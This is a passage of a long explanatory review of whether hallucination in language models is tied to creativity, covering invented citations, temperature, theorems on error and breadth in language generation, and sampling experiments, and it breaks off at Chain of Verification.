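# Hallucination, creativity and self-critique in language models

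## What is claimed about hallucination and creativity, and the terms needed to test it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Some of what they write is false but reads as fluently as the rest, and researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. They also write stories, verse and research proposals. Many people think that hallucinations and new ideas have the same source, and that training a model to hallucinate less will therefore make it less creative.

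Invented references are a standard example of hallucination. Oliver Bown, in *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, describes asking OpenAI's GPT-4 to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith L. Downing that begins "Development and the". GPT-4 answered "Development and the Baldwin Effect: Evolution by Any Other Name?" and added a sentence on what the paper was about. The second half of the title is wrong and belongs to a different paper on evolution. This is worse than no reference, because a reader may trust it, but it would work very well in a novel as the title of a biologist's paper.

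Newer models still invent references. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from published papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it without web search. In 55.4% of the answers, the model named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Some invented references end up in print. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025.

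### How a model picks its words

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Temperature is a setting in the conversion step. The program divides each score s by the temperature T, so the probability of token i is exp(s_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(s_j/T) over all tokens j. A glossary from the database company Neo4j works this out for three candidate words:

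| Temperature | "spaceman" | "toy" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2.0 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The scores behind these numbers are one unit apart, so at temperature T "spaceman" is e^(1/T) times as likely as "toy". That is about 7.4 times as likely at a temperature of 0.5, 2.7 times at 1 and 1.6 times at 2. The ranking is the same at every temperature. At 0.1 the top word could have 99.995% of the probability, and the model would give practically the same answer every time.

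People tend to treat temperature as a creativity dial because raising it makes a model more likely to choose improbable words. Cohere, a model developer, warns in its documentation that high temperature means "more randomness and less grounding" but says it can also help a model give more creative outputs. These two effects illustrate the supposed link between hallucination and creativity, though the effects researchers measure may differ. Some newer models no longer let users change the temperature. According to Real Python, a site of programming tutorials, Anthropic's models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 accept only a temperature of 1.0, and a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, reproduces an error message to the same effect. Studies that vary temperature have to exclude those models.

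At no point in this loop does anything check a statement against the world, and the first stage of training does not supply the missing check. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, a model first learns from huge amounts of text that carries no labels for true and false, only examples of fluent language. Spelling follows patterns, so spelling mistakes disappear as models grow. The title of somebody's dissertation follows no pattern, and a model that has not retained it can still produce something of the right form. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind that post, asked three models for the title of Kalai's own dissertation. One offered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", another "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games". Neither was right, nor was the third, and all of them would look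 unremarkable in a library catalogue. (The paper also proves that well-trained models of a certain kind cannot avoid some errors.)

The network may still hold some trace of the error. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine models write references on 50 computer-science topics. They then trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to tell correct authors, titles, years and other fields from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.81 and 0.92. But a classifier trained on one field, such as authors, scored close to 0.5 on the others. The network seems to have separate signals of error for different fields rather than a general marker of truth.

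### What counts as hallucination, and what counts as creativity

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, define hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods". Others cast the net wider. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, speak of an intrinsic hallucination when an output contradicts its source and an extrinsic one when it adds something the source does not contain. Their example of an extrinsic hallucination is a correct answer about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, with an extra remark about when the author finished the manuscript. They grant that the remark may be true. (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues uses "extrinsic" differently, for statements that contradict the training data or external reality, so the labels do not carry over from one paper to the next.)

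If hallucination is defined as broadly as Alansari and Luqman define it, it can be linked to creativity by definition alone, because any new idea adds something the source does not contain. Testing for a real link requires a narrower definition, in which hallucination is content offered as true that is false or has no support in the evidence, the source or the task. The words "offered as true" matter most. A novelist who makes up a professor's bibliography does not offer it as true. A model that does the same on request is producing licensed invention, which is made-up content that the task asks for or permits. Hypotheses also count as licensed invention, provided the model presents them as hypotheses.

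In the AI-written Greek poems that *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) examines, Claude 4.5 produced the word θάρραμα, which does not exist but reads as a blend of θάρρος (courage) and χάραμα (dawn). A dictionary-based error count would include it as a mistake, although it is a rather good coinage for a poem.

Alansari and Luqman instead distinguish creativity from hallucination by intention. They say creativity is deliberate, while neither the designer nor the user of a model wants it to hallucinate, though they admit a grey zone. The difficulty is that a model intends neither, as *The Promethean Dilemma of AI at the Intersection of Hallucination and Creativity*, a column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, points out. A researcher can at least tell from the prompt what the user asked for.

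*A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of more than a hundred definitions of creativity, but finds wide agreement that a creative response is both novel and useful. A response can easily be novel without being useful. Bown recalls a supermarket's recipe app that proposed a new drink, an "aromatic water mix", whose ingredients would have given off chlorine gas.

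Research on language models has adopted the psychologist J. P. Guilford's mid-twentieth-century division of creative thinking into two kinds. Divergent creativity is producing varied or unusual solutions, and convergent creativity is producing correct solutions that meet the constraints. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025) measures both with NeoCoder, a set of programming problems that forbid more and more techniques. The convergent score is the share of programs that pass every test and avoid the forbidden techniques. The divergent score is the share of a program's techniques that appear in none of the human solutions collected for the same problem. The divergent score does not depend on whether the program works, so a model can raise it with broken code, and a higher score is evidence only of novelty.

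### The case for a link

In their survey, Jiang and colleagues argue that creativity may "hide" in hallucination. They draw two historical parallels, neither of which holds up well. The first is that astronomers initially dismissed Copernicus's sun-centred system as a factual error, much as readers now dismiss a model's false statement. But Copernicus had a worked-out astronomical argument, which an invented reference lacks. The second likens an output that strays from its instructions to the experiment that did not go to plan and led Fleming to penicillin. But that accident became a discovery because Fleming noticed what it meant. The survey also cites brain studies, including one in which improvising jazz musicians activated the same areas as people making pseudo-random movements. These studies are of humans, so they apply to language models only by analogy. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge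 that research on the link between hallucination and creativity in language models is still limited.

The best-known person cited for a link between hallucination and creativity is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who spoke with Marc Benioff of Salesforce at the Dreamforce conference in September 2023. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI chief* (2023) reported the conversation under a headline that called hallucinations part of the "magic" of generative AI. Altman did say that much of the value of these systems is related to their hallucinating. He said that databases already serve people who want to look something up, and that the power of the models lies in coming up with new ideas.

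Altman's remark is more modest in the full transcript, Salesforce's *The Future of Trusted AI with Marc Benioff and Sam Altman*, than the headline suggests. He said that people want models to be "creative when you want and factual when you want", and that OpenAI was working on that. He thought "the naive way" of getting there, telling a model never to say anything it is not completely sure of, would lose the magic. Salesforce's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, an edited text of the same conversation, leaves out the words about working on it. Jiang and colleagues report Altman as arguing that hallucination is a "cornerstone" of AI's creative potential, a much stronger claim than anything in the transcript.

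### Three claims, and what would count against each

Statements like these run together three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

One claim is that hallucination and creativity share a mechanism. This is obviously true in a weak sense, since the same sampling loop produces every sentence a model writes, whether accurate or not. The version worth testing is that whatever makes a model more prone to falsehoods also makes it more prone to valuable novelty. A setting, training method or group of artificial neurons that changes one tendency but not the other would be evidence against this version.

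The Communications of the ACM column gives reasons to doubt a close link between hallucination and creativity. A model that gives its highest probability to a wrong answer will repeat that answer at low temperature, with hardly any variety. The column concludes that randomness does not have to cause hallucination, but this example actually shows that hallucination can occur without randomness. A request for a character's name does support the column's conclusion, because it has thousands of acceptable answers and a model can pick among them at random without producing a false statement. The column also suggests that unobserved factors may influence hallucination, creativity and word probabilities all at once, in which case hallucination and creativity could rise together without either causing the other.

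The trade-off claim is that reducing hallucination reduces creativity. Banerjee and colleagues expected this before they ran their experiments, reasoning that creative thinking often relies on unconventional associations that look like hallucinations. A method that lowered a model's rate of false statements while maintaining or improving its creative output would be evidence against the claim. Comparisons between different models are weaker evidence because the models differ in many other ways. For example, *LLMs Got Rhythm?* reports that GPT-4o produced almost no nonsense words and also fewer neologisms, which is consistent with a trade-off but could also result from other differences in training.

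A shared mechanism would not make a trade-off inevitable, because a model could generate freely and then filter well. A trade-off could also exist without a shared mechanism, since heavy training in caution might flatten a model's prose for reasons unrelated to where its ideas come from. Altman's remark is about the trade-off, and it covers only one crude method, abstention. Abstention does remove errors. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no answer to 52% of the questions and a wrong one to 26%, while the older o4-mini gave no answer to 1% and a wrong one to 75%. The two models answered nearly equal shares correctly, at 22% and 24%. SimpleQA includes no creative tasks, so these figures can't show whether abstention reduces "magic".

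In reply to Altman, Bown objects that people can be creative without getting their facts wrong or mistaking imagination for fact. This shows that creativity does not inherently require error. Whether a language model can also keep imagination and fact apart is an empirical question, which Bown does not claim to have answered.

The remaining claim is that some hallucinations are themselves useful. This is nearly impossible to refute, because one lucky falsehood is enough to make it true. A testable version would compare a model's unprompted falsehoods with speculations that somebody had asked for. It would count against the claim if experts, judging outputs blind, found good ideas no more often among the falsehoods, or if sorting the falsehoods took more effort than the good ideas were worth. Many of the attractive examples are also licensed invention rather than hallucination, as when a chemist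 asks for wild guesses and gets them labelled as guesses.

### Why self-critique matters to all three

Bown divides creativity into generating candidates and evaluating them. In brainstorming, for instance, participants first produce as many ideas as they can without judging them, and the evaluation comes later. Bown calls the combination of generation and evaluation adaptive creativity, and rated GPT-4 as a generator only. It could produce ideas and even comment on them, but the user had to make the final judgement.

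The other side also accepts that novelty becomes creativity only when someone or something discards the bad inventions. Jiang and colleagues want a divergent phase that stimulates hallucinations, followed by a convergent phase that separates the valuable ones from the harmful ones. In the Salesforce transcript, Altman ties intelligence to the ability to come up with novel ideas and "have a feedback loop to test those".

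Self-critique means giving that job to the model, which criticises and revises its own draft. If a model judges better than it writes, it matters much less that errors and ideas come from the same source, since the model can discard the errors afterwards and keep most of the ideas. If its judgement fails in the same places as its writing, it will pass its own plausible falsehoods and may throw out odd ideas that were right. Likewise, a useful hallucination helps only someone who can pick it out. Jiang and colleagues describe a discouraging early experiment from 2023 in which GPT-3, now many generations old, had to sift 690 suggestions for unusual uses of objects. The model could produce surprisingly good suggestions, but it failed to weed out the impractical ones.

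The evidence on these questions comes from theorems about error and variety, experiments that change how models generate text, studies that rate the same answers for both imagination and accuracy, and trials in which models judge, correct or rewrite their own work.

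## What the mathematics says about error and variety

Two groups of theorems bear on whether a model can avoid falsehoods and still produce a wide range of text. The first gives a minimum error rate for a model that has only been pretrained. The second treats generation as a game and concerns how much of a language a learner can produce if it must eventually stop making mistakes. This second group measures variety, one of the things people expect to lose when models hallucinate less, though neither group is a theory of creativity.

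### Turning a generator into a classifier

The first result rests on an observation by Kalai and colleagues that any program that generates text can also sort statements into valid and invalid ones. A statement counts as valid if the program would generate it with high enough probability. If the resulting classifier must make many mistakes, the generator must make many too.

To make this exact, they take a finite set of plausible texts and split it into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. They assume that the training text contains no errors at all, which favours the model. The classifier then faces a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. It calls an item valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The theorem is:

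error rate of the generator ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof covers two kinds of classifier mistake. If the classifier labels an error valid, the model must generate that error with a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so this one adds at least twice as much to the generator's error rate as to the classifier's. If the classifier labels a valid text invalid, the model gives that text a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model gives the texts below this threshold, taken together, about as much probability as they have in the training data. The valid ones can account for only a little of that probability, at most |V|/|E| in total, so the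 rest must be on errors.

When the model answers questions, |V| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question and |E| the smallest number of wrong ones. Suppose users ask a model for the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally often. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays and never saw the other 200. Every question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", although the training text always gives the date. The |V|/|E| term is therefore 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The other terms depend on what the model does with the 200 birthdays it never saw:

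| Behaviour on the 200 unknown birthdays | Misclassification rate | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates | 10% | 0% | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| Gives one wrong date with full confidence | 10% | 20% | none | 20% |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 10% | 20% | none | 0% |

The first model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects the right date along with the wrong ones. Those right dates make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, which gives the 10%. The model that abstains escapes the bound because it is miscalibrated, since it outputs "I don't know" far more often than the training text does. The second model is just as miscalibrated but is wrong a fifth of the time, so miscalibration allows a model to be accurate but does not guarantee it.

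It therefore matters whether real models are calibrated. The first stage of training penalises a model for giving low probability to text that actually occurs. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little probability overall, scaling their probabilities by a common factor would reduce the penalty, and δ is the slope of the penalty under that rescaling. Once training has settled at a minimum, δ should be close to zero, provided the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment. OpenAI's measurements, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it.

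"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining. It therefore rejects the common statement that all language models must hallucinate. Anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a database of questions and answers with a calculator and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be useless for most of what people ask of a chatbot, and it would never produce a new idea.

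The theorem shows only that generating valid text is at least as hard, in this sense, as recognising it. Experiments are needed to measure how much trained models' performance differs between the two tasks.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound is useful only if something forces the classifier to make mistakes. Facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, do.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) was the first paper to express this as a rate, using an estimator that Alan Turing devised. If a fifth of the entries in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species that appear there only once, about a fifth of future sightings will be of species not in the notebook. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about a fifth of the birthdays that come up later will be ones the model never saw. A calibrated model will guess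 at those, and nearly all the guesses will be wrong.

The later work extends the result to prompts and to training text that contains abstentions. With N training examples and a share sr of facts that appear once, the error rate is, with 99% probability, at least

sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The third term is large for small N, which weakens the bound. With sr at 20%, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 7.7% for a million examples and 18.0% for a hundred million. The proof is in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues. Training cannot depend on answers that the model never saw, so the proof treats those answers as if they were drawn after training. On such facts any classifier has an expected error of one half. The supplement also constructs a calibrated model that memorises every fact it has seen and guesses evenly on the rest.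 Its error rate comes very close to the bound, so there is little room to strengthen it.

According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination. But the argument does not explain some hallucinations, such as invented references. Authors publicise their work, so few titles should appear only once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network stores titles less well than a database would. They also attribute miscounted letters to a poor model. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted 2 or 3 Ds in DEEPSEEK, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counts reliably.

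The |V|/|E| term matters most for the supposed trade-off with creativity. It is tiny for birthdays but grows with the number of acceptable answers, which is huge for open-ended requests such as the one for a character's name. When there are as many valid answers as errors, the term reaches 1 and the bound disappears. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect errors in open-ended work, or to think that a model must get facts wrong to do such work well.

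### Why later training does not stop the guessing

Later stages of training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined grade this way.

Their 2026 paper shows that the resulting scores can be misleading. In a new run of SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini again made far fewer errors than o4-mini, but o4-mini had higher accuracy (20.6% against 16.0%) because it almost never declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues then told both models that errors carried no penalty and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini came out slightly ahead, with 21.8% against 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the first test did not reflect less knowledge.

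"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes discouraging guesses by stating the marking scheme in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. Answering then raises a model's expected score only if its probability of being right is greater than t. At a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points, and at 90% it is 9.

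A February 2026 experiment tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with and without a stated marking scheme. It also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Without a stated scheme, the safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, in Grok 4's case from 49% to 36%. A developer judging by accuracy alone would reject it. With the scheme stated, the safeguard improved scores at every penalty. (Where there was no penalty for errors, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.) At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had abstained every time.

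Part of the apparent downside of reducing hallucination is therefore a lower test score, which a different scoring scheme would fix. But a model that abstains on everything also makes no errors, and this first theory doesn't distinguish a careful model that still says a great deal from one that says almost nothing.

### A game with an unknown language

In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed a game called language generation in the limit. A "language" here is an infinite set of valid strings, and any string outside the set is a hallucination.

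An adversary and a learner both know a collection of candidate languages. The adversary secretly chooses one of them, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, provided that every string of K eventually appears. After each string, the learner must name a string of K that the adversary has not yet shown. Nobody tells the learner whether it was right. The learner succeeds if, after some finite time, it makes no more mistakes.

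Gold in the 1960s and later Angluin studied a harder version of the problem, in which the learner must identify which language K is. This is impossible for most interesting collections of languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generating is possible for every countable collection, meaning every collection that one can write out as a list.

Their method, as Kleinberg and Wei (2025) explain in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, keeps a chain of candidate languages that all fit the examples so far, each contained in the one before, and works its way down the chain. Once it has reached K or any language inside K, all its outputs are valid. But it can never determine whether it has got there, so it keeps descending, and its outputs may shrink to a vanishing fraction of K. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Language Generation Made Simple*, give an English equivalent,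 a generator that writes "this generator is good", then "very good", then "very very good", and so on for ever. Every sentence is valid and new. This narrowing to a small part of the valid outputs is called mode collapse.

A toy collection of languages whose strings are whole numbers helps in comparing the theorems that followed. One candidate language contains all the positive whole numbers. Each of the others contains the powers of two (2, 4, 8 and so on) and every number up to some limit. A learner that names only powers of two never errs, but powers of two are so rare among large numbers that it covers almost none of K if K is the full set. To cover more, it must sometimes name a number that isn't a power of two, such as 37, which is an error if K is the language whose limit is 36.

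### Full breadth is usually out of reach

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, studied a generator's range, the set of strings it could output at a given moment. They call a generator consistent if, with enough training data, its range contains only valid unseen strings, and say that it has breadth if its range contains all of them. They proved that no generator in a very large class can have both properties if a learner cannot identify the collection. The class includes every system that writes one token at a time, including today's language models. Their main result concerns random samples rather than an adversary's choices, but they also proved a version for the game.

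The toy collection shows why. The adversary starts by revealing 1, 2, 3 and so on. At some point the learner's range must widen to all the remaining numbers, or it would fail if K were the full set. If this happens when the adversary has reached 36, everything so far also fits the language with limit 36, so the adversary now reveals only powers of two. The learner must eventually narrow its range to powers of two, or it would fail for that language. The adversary then reveals 37, 38 and so on until the range widens again. It can repeat this forever, making the learner's range wrong infinitely often.

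Weakening the breadth requirement does not help much. Kalavasis and colleagues show that the impossibility remains even if the generator may leave out any finite number of valid strings, as long as the set of strings it can produce eventually stops changing. Their original theorem covered only a certain class of generators, but Charikar and Pabbaraju then found a collection of languages for which no generator of any kind can achieve full breadth.

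Examples of invalid strings do help. If the learner also sees strings labelled "not in the language", it can achieve both consistency and full breadth for every countable collection. In the toy case, one such label on 37 rules out the full set at once. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback, which marks outputs a model should not produce. The support is somewhat loose, since the theorem allows an endless supply of correct labels, while human raters give a limited number, some of them mistaken. Still, the feedback that removes hallucinations also makes full variety possible, which is the opposite of what the trade-off claim predicts.

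### Half the language, with finitely many errors

Kleinberg and Wei measure breadth by everything the learner says over the whole game, rather than by what it could say at a given moment. They put the strings of K in a fixed order, for instance by importance, and look at the share of the first n strings that the learner ever names before the adversary shows them. The lower density is the limit inferior of this share, meaning the lowest value it keeps coming arbitrarily close to as n grows.

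By this measure, the Kleinberg–Mullainathan algorithm can score zero. Kleinberg and Wei first found an algorithm that always scores at least 1/8 on any countable collection of languages, with only finitely many errors. Later in 2025, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raised the guarantee to 1/2, which is the best possible. If the adversary reveals only part of the language, with density α, the guarantee is α/2.

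A simple rule reaches one half in the toy collection. When the adversary reveals a power of two, the learner names another power of two. Otherwise, it names the smallest number that neither player has named. If the limit is 36, the adversary has only 31 ordinary numbers to reveal, so the learner errs at most 31 times. If K is the full set, the learner names the smallest remaining number after nearly every number the adversary reveals, so it ends up with half.

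An adversary that keeps revealing the first string nobody has named can limit even a learner that knew K from the start to half of it. On this definition, then, having to stop hallucinating does not reduce variety compared with perfect knowledge of the language. Cai and colleagues have since given a much simpler algorithm for the one-half result, with a proof checked in the proof language Lean. They also show that a randomised learner can cover 1 − 1/e of the language, about 63%, if the adversary must fix the order in which it reveals strings in advance.

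The same game yields both an impossibility theorem and a reassuring one because the two papers define variety differently. Kalavasis and colleagues require the learner's range to be exactly right from some point on, which is impossible in the toy game because the range has to keep widening and narrowing. Kleinberg and Wei let outputs accumulate, so a learner can make up for long narrow stretches with the broader ones between them. The first definition better fits the goal of a model that offers every valid idea on request, while the second better fits the worry that models will gradually make all writing alike, because it concerns what they produce over time.

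### When errors buy breadth

Accumulating outputs over an endless game is a lenient measure, because a string counts however late the learner produces it. Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) add deadlines in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, so that a string counts only if the learner produces it by a time that depends on the string's place in the order.

Ganju and colleagues prove that for some collections, every learner that eventually stops making errors has a density of zero, whatever the deadlines are. The toy collection has the structure that their proof uses. The adversary reveals only powers of two for a very long time. A learner that has to stop making errors must also keep to powers of two, so it misses the deadlines for ordinary numbers. A learner that may keep guessing ordinary numbers, but ever more rarely, can name them in time. Allowing an error rate that falls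 towards zero is enough to bring the density back to one half if the deadlines grow faster than linearly with a string's rank, but not if they grow only linearly.

Of these theorems, this one comes closest to supporting the trade-off claim, because allowing a model some errors lets it produce more varied output. But the share of outputs that are errors can shrink towards zero.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) show in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that more error does not always allow more breadth. They let the learner make errors forever and define its hallucination rate as the long-run share of steps on which it is wrong. Since a breadth of one half is already possible for countable collections with finitely many errors, they turn to uncountable collections, which are too large to write out as a list. For every rate above zero, they construct such a collection that a learner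 can handle at that rate but not at any lower one. At the extreme is the collection of all infinite sets of whole numbers, where the adversary can make every output wrong by always revealing a number larger than any named so far.

The most telling example is the collection of all sets of whole numbers that contain every power of two. The target set K might be the powers of two plus 37 and 1,001, or plus all the odd numbers, or plus any other selection. A learner that names only powers of two never errs, but its output can have zero density in K. Suppose the learner also tries to name ordinary numbers, meaning those that aren't powers of two. On odd turns the adversary reveals the smallest ordinary number that nobody has named, and on even turns it reveals the next power of two. K is whatever it ends up revealing. If the learner is first to name an ordinary number, the adversary never reveals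 that number, so the guess is wrong. The learner is therefore right only about powers of two, which are a vanishing share of K because K still includes at least a quarter of the ordinary numbers. Its breadth remains zero however many errors it is allowed.

Guessing widens the range of valid things a learner can say only if its examples carry some information about what it has not seen. Otherwise, guessing only adds falsehoods. In the toy collection, a learner that sees 37 can infer that 35 is also valid, but in the collection that Panigrahi and colleagues use, it can infer nothing about any other ordinary number. Birthdays present the same problem, because no pattern connects the known ones to the unknown ones.

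### Valid is not the same as valuable

Breadth in all these theorems means variety among valid outputs. A learner that names half of the whole numbers has excellent breadth without doing anything creative. The measure also does not reflect individual achievements. A generator could omit every masterpiece ever written and score the same, because leaving out any finite number of strings does not change a density.

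*Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) extends the game to include the value of statements, using mathematics as the example. The statements that a proof checker accepts include a smaller, unknown set of valuable ones. The learner can consult the checker as often as it likes, and it sees examples from the existing literature, which covers a share α of the valuable statements. The checker does not help the learner tell valuable statements from trivial ones. To show how easy it is to produce trivial statements, the researchers had a short script generate and verify an identity that involves the golden ratio, the Gamma function and the Riemann zeta function but amounts to 1 + 1 = 2.

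The checker allows the learner to cover every valuable statement while asserting only true ones, which is not always possible without it. The learner's remaining mistakes are true but trivial statements. Li and colleagues construct a family of cases in which a learner that produces only finitely many trivial statements can cover at most α/2 of the valuable ones, where α is the fraction of valuable statements recorded in the literature. If the learner may keep producing trivial statements forever, even at a rate that falls towards zero, the maximum rises to 1 − α/2. When the literature records a fifth of what is valuable, these limits are 10% and 90%. Greater variety can therefore require more trivial output even when hallucination is impossible, and a perfect fact-checker would not remove the need to judge what is worth keeping.

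All the results about the game describe the worst case, in which an adversary picks the language and the order of the examples to cause the most errors or the least variety. Ordinary training text has no such adversary, so a real model may do better than these worst-case bounds. The results also describe only what happens in the limit. "Finitely many errors" can mean a dozen, or more than any model will ever have time to make, and a guarantee of one half may take hold only after more strings than anyone will ever generate.

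## Experiments that change how a model generates

The theorems describe worst cases and idealised learners, so they don't show how closely error and variety are linked in a real model. A direct way to test this is to keep the model the same, change how it generates text, and measure the effect on its errors and ideas.

### Temperature

Temperature is the easiest setting to change. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's open model Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2. Thirty-six people then rated five stories each. They judged novelty by comparing each story with a reference story that the model had written by always choosing the most probable token.

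Peeperkorn and colleagues found that each extra unit of temperature raised novelty by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale and lowered coherence by about 0.24 points, which adds up to about 0.6 and 0.5 points across the full temperature range. These effects are small and come from one prompt, 31 stories and raters who agreed only loosely about novelty. The researchers also generated 100 stories at each temperature and mapped their meanings. Stories generated at higher temperatures mostly stayed within the same range of meanings as those generated at lower ones, so raising the temperature mainly improved the chance of finding something different in a small sample.

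Later studies also report limited effects from temperature. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) reports no discernible correlation between temperature and convergent creativity, and *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reports no systematic effect on style. In *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026), Llama 3 8B proposed more diverse molecules as the temperature rose from 0.25 to 1.0, with no loss of validity. Above that range, its molecules met the set constraint less reliably. Some decline is inevitable at high enough temperatures because all tokens approach equal probability, as *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains.

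### Fifty answers to each question

*Shakespearean Sparks* (He, Zhang and Cheng, 2025) provides the most direct experimental support for a trade-off. The researchers used four Llama models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. A language model is a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below, and normally only the last layer produces the probabilities for the next token. The researchers used a technique that lets earlier layers produce text as well, and sampled 50 answers to each question from each layer.

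The test used 600 factual questions from TriviaQA and 256 from Natural Questions, all with at least three accepted answers. The hallucination score for a layer is the number of wrong answers divided by 50. The creativity score is the number of distinct right answers. A program converts each right answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and counts it as distinct if its cosine similarity to every earlier right answer is below 0.8.

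When He and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, the creativity and hallucination scores both rose. Both also tended to be higher in larger models, and Llama 2 13B had the highest creativity score. The researchers conclude that creativity always comes with hallucination.

The arithmetic of sampling explains much of the temperature result. Suppose a question has two right answers and one wrong one, and the model gives its favourite a score two points above the other two. The softmax formula then gives these results for 50 samples:

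| Model's favourite answer | Error rate at 0.6 | Error rate at 1.0 | Distinct right answers at 0.6 | Distinct right answers at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3.3% | 10.7% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Wrong | 93.3% | 78.7% | 1.6 | 2.0 |

If the model's most likely answer is right, a higher temperature moves probability to the other right answer and to the wrong one, so variety and error rise together. If its most likely answer is wrong, variety still rises but error falls. Temperature therefore raises both only where the model's first choice is usually better than its alternatives, which is common but not universal.

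The creativity score is also a poor measure of creativity. It credits only answers on a list of accepted answers, so it measures how much of a known set the model covers, much like breadth in the theorems. A correct answer missing from the list would count as a hallucination, and so would any mistake, including one from an early layer that later layers would normally have corrected. The molecule study allowed a much larger set of valid outputs, which may be why variety there could increase for a while without more errors.

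The result for model size is weaker still, because the four models come from three generations of Llama and differences in training could also explain the pattern. The models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024. He and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of creativity is narrow, and leave open-ended tasks and larger models to future work.

The layer-by-layer results are less consistent than the trade-off. He and colleagues weighted the accuracy and variety scores equally and looked for the layer with the highest total. It was layer 8 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, layer 4 of 40 in Llama 2 13B and layer 30 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. The last layer did not have the highest total in any of these models, but a user who cared more about accuracy than variety would weight the scores differently and might choose another layer.

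### Three methods of reducing hallucination

Lowering the temperature is an imprecise way to reduce errors. Banerjee and colleagues kept it at 1.0 and instead tested three methods designed for the purpose: Chain of Verification, DoLa and retrieval.

Chain of Verification makes a model check its own draft. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a request for politicians born in New York:

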